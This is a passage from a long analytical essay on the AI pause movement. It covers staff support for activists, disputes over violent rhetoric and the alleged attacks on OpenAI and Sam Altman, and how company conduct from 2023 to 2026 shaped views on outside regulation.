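The evidence about Google DeepMind comes from Trazzi, one of the strikers. He wrote during the strike that people on the street, including employees of Google and Google DeepMind, had given him a lot of support. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post introducing his documentary, he said that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He gave no names or numbers in either post. Staff who disapproved also had less reason to talk to him. And an employee could admire the strikers, or worry about their health, without backing Trazzi's demand that Demis Hassabis promise to halt if every other major company did.

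### Whether harsh language works

Elmore's fundraising post led to a long argument about her tone. She had written that working at an AI lab was "evil" and told EAs that they were tedious to deal with. One commenter found her willingness to criticise major organisations refreshing, and suspected it was very effective at attracting disillusioned EAs who still cared about EA's causes but had grown tired of its manners and professionalism.

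Several others said they had reacted the opposite way. One was undecided about a pause and agreed with Elmore about conflicts of interest, but said that being told "you are just wrong" irritated them and made them less inclined to consider her case. Another had muted her on social media more than a year earlier, though they admired her courage. A third asked her to check whether her donors had come from the angry posts or from her earlier arguments for a pause. Elmore answered that she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, "not bc I was nice to them".

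Jason, the donor who had supported PauseAI US, found that one of Elmore's harshest forum posts had a net score of only 3 from 60 votes, so it had many supporters as well as opponents. Two of her comments accusing EAs of being too close to the companies had scored 51 and 39. Forum users evidently tolerate some anger, but it's unclear from the votes whether it led anyone to join PauseAI US or leave an AI company.

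"Sellout" affected at least one observer. Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* quotes the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding until Elmore's reply made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He found her bluntness clarifying. A reader of the same post already thought that Carlsmith had probably made a bad decision, but still wanted Elmore to explain the insult. The word seems to have worked better as a prompt to think again than as an argument.

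Elmore has since gone further with a thought experiment she calls "Holly's basilisk", in which the world stops AI in time and then puts company staff on trial, as the Allies did with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. She told Shapira that she opposed vigilante justice and wanted employees to imagine how others would judge them, and to leave. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US and agrees with her about most things, but he thought governments should ban the work and punish only people who broke the ban afterwards.

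### Staff who agree, and staff who say nothing

By September 2026, some employees were publicly saying much of what activists say about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the risk of extinction. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

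Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic when they wrote this. They agreed with Elmore about the danger but not that they had to leave, and Hubinger believed the company was trying its best. Even Coxon's criticism was milder than Elmore's. He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the race would force it to cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company for money.

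Coxon and Marks also made claims about their colleagues. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The Axios journalists spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. These accounts support each other, but frightened employees may be more willing to talk to reporters, and nobody has published a representative survey of staff.

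An employee who says nothing publicly may think the risk is small, or may share the activists' fears but prefer to argue internally. Carlsmith said that confidential information, informal pressure and lack of time could keep him from writing, and that he would not feel obliged to speak up whenever he disagreed with Anthropic. Legal agreements may matter less than they once did. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic makes people sign non-disparagement agreements, but Carlsmith had written months earlier that the company had stopped using its secret ones and no longer enforced those already signed. Some reasons are more ordinary. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) begins with the writer's regret that a vacation made them miss the July statement by AI company employees.

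## Responses to threats and violence

PauseAI and StopAI both say they are committed to nonviolence. But in November 2025 and April 2026, police investigated alleged threats or attacks against OpenAI by men who had been in contact with both groups. A dispute over a remark by a campaigner at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) involved no violence, but it also raised the question of whether people who warn of extinction share responsibility for what frightened listeners do.

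### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Its communications staff had written on Slack that a man from StopAI had expressed interest in physically harming employees, WIRED reported. The company told anyone leaving the building to remove their badge and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of the security team later said there was no sign of an active threat.

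According to Goldman, callers told police that Sam Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder, was threatening to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. City Journal said it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man in the emergency call. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, and the claims about him remain allegations.

StopAI said in a public statement that Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing to give him access to the group's money. According to the statement, he had also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. City Journal reported that he wanted the money for a weapon, which the statement does not say. StopAI blocked the money, informed the police and expelled him. When members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault, he accepted responsibility, and they did not think he was an immediate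 threat. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and him gone, so they warned the AI companies' security teams.

StopAI reported Kirchner, one of its founders, to the police, but its statement was still poorly received on the EA Forum. The statement ended by telling Kirchner that, as far as StopAI knew, he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." In the thread *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (2025), the user Jason called that slogan "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people had reason to be afraid. Jason's comment, which had a score of 60, also said Kirchner should never work on AI issues again in any capacity. Another user read the message to Kirchner more charitably, as meaning only that he hadn't actually hurt anyone in the outside world.

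PauseAI US condemned the threat and explained its past contact with Kirchner. It said that StopAI had formed because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal protests, and that the two groups had never worked together. But before StopAI existed, Kirchner had organised protests under the name "No AGI", and PauseAI US had collaborated with him on the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, which included the disputed demand about the Pentagon. PauseAI US said it had done most of the organising for that protest and had followed its usual rules.

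Those rules are fairly strict. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site, and one volunteer makes sure the crowd doesn't block the pavement. Organisers also check signs and sometimes reject them, for instance if a picture of blood could suggest violence, and they don't allow figurative language that someone could take as a threat.

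The rules give PauseAI US a good answer to anyone who says its protests are threatening. But they could do little about Kirchner, because PauseAI had lost whatever influence it had over him by enforcing them.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

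Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyer said in July that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No outlet appears to have reported a verdict, so the accusations are unproven.

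Some commentators called the accused a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as usual when banning someone, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

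Goldman quoted one of the messages, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It could easily have come from someone urging people to join a march. The poster sent few messages and had no role in PauseAI, which is good evidence that the group did not direct him. It is weaker evidence that nothing he read on the server influenced him, because a person can read a server every day and rarely post.

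StopAI said that, several months before the attack, he had also joined its online forum, introduced himself, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

Journalists started asking Elmore about the suspect while she was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that PauseAI US was being "really smeared", since the suspect had used the global organisation's server and had gone no further towards joining. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day.

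Transformer contrasted reactions like these with the glee of many people outside the field. Some Instagram users joked about paying the suspect's bail, apparently under their real names. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### Yudkowsky's argument against violence

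Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest response from a safety researcher in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Some critics had argued that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone ought to favour violence. Yudkowsky answered that violence would not prevent extinction. He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people in California. Stopping one executive or company would achieve little, since someone would replace the executive and other companies would buy the chips. Blocking a single coal plant leaves slightly less carbon in the air, but he argued that closing 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little.

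Yudkowsky wants governments to use force if necessary. He thinks lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules and avoid punishment by obeying them. In a 2023 TIME article, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he later complained that opponents had turned this into a call for bombing data centres. His complaint is fair, because the article was proposing a way to enforce a treaty. One reader found an older interview in which he spoke loosely about using nuclear weapons in connection with such a treaty, but he had already withdrawn those words and apologised.

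He also wrote that nonviolent movements succeed more often. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who had reviewed the research on protest, put the chance that violent protests don't work at 80%, but the chance that they backfire at only 40%. The commenter cited a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Peaceful protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated effect of violent protest was slightly negative (−0.04), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments don't establish that violence harmed the cause. Another commenter objected that researchers would be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works, and that violent groups that win can intimidate people into describing them as something other than violent. Studies of readers' sympathies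 also don't directly show whether a government would sign a treaty after an attack on an executive.

The practical argument left some readers uneasy because it seemed to imply that terrorism would be acceptable if it worked. One commenter reported that Yudkowsky had denied this elsewhere and linked to an older essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. The same commenter reported that other safety people had said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that saying so would not persuade anyone contemplating it.

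A few commenters did not reject violence in principle. One wrote that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people with no other recourse will leave alone those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Another asked whether any moral principle makes violence by private citizens always wrong. None of these comments came from an organisation, but they are a reason not to call the community's condemnation unanimous.

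### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

CAIS had faced a dispute about violent language before the OpenAI lockdown. In 2025 it hired John Sherman to talk to the general public about AI risk. Sherman was a former television journalist whose podcast on the subject had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers. CAIS's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, quoted his description of extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", so CAIS knew it was hiring someone who used frightening language.

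A little over two weeks later, CAIS parted ways with Sherman. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race would be to go to the labs and "burn them down". CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once the public learned their lives were being risked, the reasonable reaction would be to shut AI down.

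His explanation is plausible for someone who talks for hours on a podcast, but it requires listeners to take burning the labs to mean closing them. CAIS evidently accepted vivid descriptions of the danger but would not accept describing arson as the right response to it.

EA Forum users disagreed about whether CAIS should have let Sherman go. dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, thought CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign and made the campaigners look as if they had a point. Another user thought the decision was probably wrong, but that CAIS may have wanted to protect its position as one of perhaps two organisations that openly cared about extinction, pushed for legislation and were still respectable enough to attract big donors. A third thought people needed to say the kind of thing Sherman had said, but perhaps at a different organisation.

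The most critical user called Sherman's remarks "perilously close" to incitement and said that speakers are responsible for how their most troubled listeners might react, not just typical ones. They claimed that violence by people partly influenced by ideas from the rationalist community had already killed up to six people. Someone replied that incitement under American law requires a clear call for violence in the near future, which Sherman had not made. The critic agreed that the remarks were legal but still thought them irresponsible. Four days after making the argument, the critic cited the news about OpenAI as confirmation.

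CAIS continued its public outreach. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as head of public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, criticised the activists to Goldman. She argued that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers looking for a purpose can be radicalised even if no one tells them to hurt people. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that attacking one of them is the lesser evil. Weiss-Blatt did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

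Some of what the two men reportedly said fits this account. In a press release quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Kirchner compared building superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved and everyone else on Earth. Court filings describe Moreno-Gama's writings as warning of "impending extinction". Both men evidently cared about the danger that activists warn of. But many people hold the same belief and have harmed nobody, so the belief alone can't be a sufficient explanation.

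PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, as a way "to give people something other than violence to do". Transformer compared the situation to climate activism, which has warned of catastrophe for decades without producing the violence against oil executives that might be expected if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since few climate campaigners say that everybody will die within years.

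Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He pointed out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, turned to violence after nobody heeded their concerns. Their example supports giving people lawful ways to protest, though it also suggests that these may stop preventing violence if politicians ignore them.

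Yudkowsky made a different argument, about a movement's responsibility to the public. He thought its leaders should ask their followers to behave, as they do, but can't be expected to succeed every time when some followers are mentally ill. If critics had to stay silent whenever an unstable person might react badly, nobody could warn of any serious danger. This is a strong argument against silence but a much weaker defense of Sherman's remark, because a campaigner can warn of extinction without mentioning arson.

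Both sides may be right, since warnings could push a few people towards violence while protest groups hold others back. The three cases can't show which effect is larger. Sherman's involved no violence, no court has established what Kirchner did, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer attributes his state of mind to psychosis. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both found organised groups, which counts somewhat against the idea that such groups keep people peaceful. However, Kirchner's colleagues alerted the police.

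Even if extinction warnings did cause both men's alleged actions, two cases are too few to show whether protest groups halved or doubled the rate of violence. If such cases occur independently and at random, a count of two is compatible with an average of about 0.2 to 7 over a similar period.

People also attack targets connected with AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. *AISN #71*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, mentions someone who shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor after a vote for a data centre and left a note saying "NO DATA CENTERS". Cases like this make it harder to know how much violence there would be if nobody had warned of extinction. The news also would not cover anyone who was close to desperation but felt better after joining a peaceful protest.

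## How company conduct from 2023 to 2025 changed views of outside pressure

In 2023 activists could only predict that AI companies would put competition ahead of their safety promises. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI and then other companies gave them examples to cite. Several insiders said these events had ended their faith in voluntary restraint. Most of them then called for regulation, but few called for a pause.

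### The failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, it left the non-profit's board in charge so that its mission of benefiting humanity would come before profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, left the board.

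Six months later, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a model for other companies. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, but they now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

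Their account comes from the losing side, and the board had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure. The episode is therefore better evidence of who controls OpenAI than of how it handles dangerous models. The employees' support for Altman is also hard to interpret, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused to sign their letter, later described pressure to sign.

### The Superalignment team and the exit agreements

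In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

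William Saunders, a former member of the team, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) also describes long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen GPT-4. Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

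Aschenbrenner said that the promise of computing power had drawn many people to the team and that OpenAI broke it. The blogger Zvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal in *OpenAI #8*. According to that account, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weak security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI gave him a warning and later fired him, officially for leaking information, but he said the company told him he would have received only another warning if he hadn't written the memo. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for informing the board that was supposed to oversee it.

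The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements became public in the same month. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested he had known. OpenAI later released most former employees from the agreements. Until then, their silence was not reliable evidence that they approved of the company.

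Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its models became more capable, and in 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

People outside OpenAI also reconsidered. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that EA organisations should stop giving it free help. The post scored 266 points on the EA Forum. The person who ran the job board had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety, but did not regard a listing as an endorsement. The site had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety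 roles. Leike had lost faith in OpenAI but evidently still believed in working inside an AI company, since he moved to Anthropic.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Seven signed by name, while the four who still worked at OpenAI and two former employees signed anonymously. They wrote that special corporate structures were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

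They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the fourth and last request was "obviously crazy", since it would let safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose secrets. He argued that company leaders had long tolerated, and even supported, employees who talked publicly about extinction, and that this depended on trusting them not to leak. Zvi agreed that the request asked a lot, but doubted that OpenAI would punish employees only for leaking.

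Not everyone who signed the letter had changed their mind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

The letter's signatories also asked companies for further voluntary promises, though they did not trust the companies to keep them. By September, Saunders was asking Congress for legal protections.

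### Lobbying over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have put some of this into law by requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety protocol and protecting employees who reported dangerous models to the state's attorney general. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) notes that a legislative committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in June, shortly after the open letter and the revelations about exit agreements. The timing suggests that former employees' public complaints had some effect on the bill.

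Altman had called for government regulation in testimony to Congress, but in August 2024 OpenAI (2024) formally opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that the federal government should handle national security risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported.

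Two days after OpenAI's letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. They pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar threat to leave over the EU's AI Act and had not carried it out. They also argued that the bill mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily, and that Congress had no intention of passing anything serious.

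A company can support federal regulation and oppose a state bill without contradiction, and OpenAI had endorsed several bills in Congress. But Altman had once said OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", which weakens that defence. Saunders and Kokotajlo also acknowledged that not every company had behaved the same way. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, some of which Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked, and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial and that the company could comply with it.

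In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Leike was among them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month, although *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that over 4,000 people had called his office in support.

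### The disputes of 2025

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains a model's safety information. Google had promised governments that it would publish this information for its most capable models. It described the release as experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. PauseAI's open letter to Hassabis cited Google's promise in criticizing the release.

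At the end of 2024, OpenAI also planned to end its non-profit's control of the business, arguing that it needed to raise far more capital. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring in October. People who had opposed the first plan could reasonably conclude that outside pressure worked, but the most effective pressure came from officials with legal power over the company.

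During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including the youth organisation Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode regarded the subpoena as intimidation. Achiam, who a year earlier had defended company leaders' tolerance of criticism, wrote on X that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He did not leave OpenAI or endorse outside pressure.

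In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its organisers wanted national rules that would not slow American companies. This gave people who hoped regulation would replace voluntary promises a reason to think the industry would resist regulation too.

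### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was the most detailed voluntary promise, and people who distrusted OpenAI often cited it as proof that a company could do better. GovAI traced how successive versions of the policy weakened the company's commitment to stop.

| Version | When Anthropic could proceed without the required safeguards |
|---|---|
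| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

Smaller changes came in between. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Critics saw Anthropic adjusting the standard just as it took effect.

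In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to the ambiguous test results that Karnofsky described, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and later requirements that no company could meet alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it made no sense to promise to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. The new policy instead requires public risk reports and a list of safety goals. In April 2026 the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

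GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what its employees had told people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi recalls a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the words "we commit to pause", and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines,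 not that the lines would never move.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought critics were reading too much into Hubinger's comment. But he agreed that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were and deserved criticism for it. He also disclosed that staff had been able to read early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025, over a year before Anthropic announced it.

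For Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy was the second time an assurance from the company had failed. In 2022, Anthropic employees had reassured him that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it, and now that had "caved" too. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that he was slowly coming to think he would have predicted the companies better if he had expected EAs there to rationalise broken promises. Both men already worried about the AI race, so the rewrite mainly changed their opinion of the people in it.

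### From broken promises to outside enforcement

People argued from these cases that companies make safety promises that are easy to keep at the time, then revise them once competition makes them hard to keep, and that nobody outside the company has the power to stop this. They concluded that someone other than the company has to enforce any safeguard that matters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky overstated the second step when he wrote that he could recall only one exception to AI companies abandoning expensive safety promises when the time came to keep them. The exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. But Anthropic also built its ASL-3 safeguards, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks the company would not have achieved the same protection against misuse without the policy. Those safeguards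 were a burden, but one Anthropic could bear while still competing. The cases better support a narrower rule, that companies may keep promises they can fulfill while competing, but not promises to stop competing.

The companies and their critics largely agree on this narrower rule. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that "We can't leave this up to the companies" was true and that he was content for regulators to take this message from the policy change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

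People who want outside pressure on AI companies disagree about what kind is needed. After the departures from OpenAI, one EA Forum writer argued that safety researchers had avoided confrontation because they hoped to improve the company from within. Since this was no longer possible, the writer said, people should increase the pressure from outside. Toner and Saunders, who had seen more of OpenAI than this writer had, asked for something milder.

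Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that she had learned from her time on the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She proposed transparency rules, independent audits, whistleblower protection, clearer liability and more technical experts in government. She called these measures light-touch and thought they would help Congress notice if it later needed to do more. Saunders asked for independent testing before and after release and a clear contact point for whistleblowers but, like Toner, did not ask for a pause.

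This milder response fits the evidence from OpenAI. If a company silences employees and cuts its tests short, that is a reason to protect whistleblowers and require outside testing. It doesn't show that researchers can't make advanced AI safe, which someone would need to believe to want an indefinite halt. Voluntary policies have also helped produce laws, since California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish frameworks like Anthropic's. Thomas added that one advantage of trying out rules voluntarily is that a company can drop a bad rule before it becomes law.

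Anthropic's case is harder to address with transparency alone. Version 3 already provides a good deal of transparency, but it would let Anthropic publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and go ahead anyway. GovAI's researchers doubted that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a conditional pause, so the obvious replacement is a law that holds every company to one. That is more than Toner requested but much less than the indefinite halt Elmore wants.

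The case for protest also assumes that governments won't pass such a law unless the public demands it. The veto of SB 1047 and the industry's political spending support this, though thousands of calls did not save the bill. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, I.M.J. McInnis complained that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as a given when its own leaders had helped cause it. McInnis wanted Dario Amodei to stop dismissing a pause and tell the public that one was possible and desirable. GovAI made the same point more gently, arguing that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind them all.

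### Whether company conduct changed minds

Pause activism began before any of these events, when OpenAI's board still looked powerful and Anthropic had not yet published a scaling policy. Company conduct therefore can't explain why the movement started, though it may have helped the movement recruit.

Toner, McCauley and Kokotajlo are the best evidence that company conduct changed minds, because each described a hopeful view, said what had ended it, and made some sacrifice in acting. Kokotajlo, for example, expected to lose his shares. However, people who resign are not typical of those who witnessed the same events, and these three turned towards regulation and transparency.

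Even in their testimony, company conduct is hard to separate from faster AI progress. Saunders began by describing how OpenAI's new model had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal, a better result than he had achieved after years of training. He thought AGI was plausible within three years. Kokotajlo complained that spending on safety had not risen along with the models' abilities, so the same budget would have worried him less if the models had stopped improving.

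Others cited only progress in the technology. Neither Denkenberger nor the LessWrong commenter who thought a pause was more timely in 2026 than in 2023 mentioned a broken promise.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy also moved people in the other direction, or prompted them to say they had moved. The AI researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer thought this plausible, and believed that racing gave most people alive the best chance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed his first point, about voluntary slowdowns. Both men had seen the same promises fail as the activists had, but concluded that companies should make fewer of them.

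Many views did not change. Yudkowsky said he had never had any faith in the scaling policy, and McInnis had expected it to weaken. Habryka believed that Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but he had thought the old policy unworkable and did not want the company to stop because of that policy. If it did, he feared, others would think it had trapped itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold its rivals back.

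One reader of Zvi's article had completely changed their mind and no longer took anything Anthropic published at face value. But the same reader was distressed that the community was angrier with Anthropic for breaking safety promises than with OpenAI, which the reader thought laughed at the idea of safety. If outside pressure falls hardest on the companies that make the most safety promises, other companies have a reason not to make any.

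## Researchers and organisations that came to endorse a halt or joined protests

Toner and Saunders asked for regulation after what they had seen at OpenAI. Other people in AI safety went further, though not all of them should be counted as converts to pause activism. Some endorsed a halt in principle, usually by signing a statement, and some campaigned for one. Others backed an activist group with money or a public recommendation, or attended a protest.

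People and organisations often support pause activism in one way but not in others. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, which is among the clearest endorsements anyone has given an activist group. ControlAI campaigns but doesn't demonstrate, and the British lawmakers who backed its statement wanted binding regulation, which is not the same as a halt.

### MIRI's turn to campaigning

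The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its position more than any other organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on technical research, much of it private. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that its latest research push, begun three years earlier, had "largely failed".

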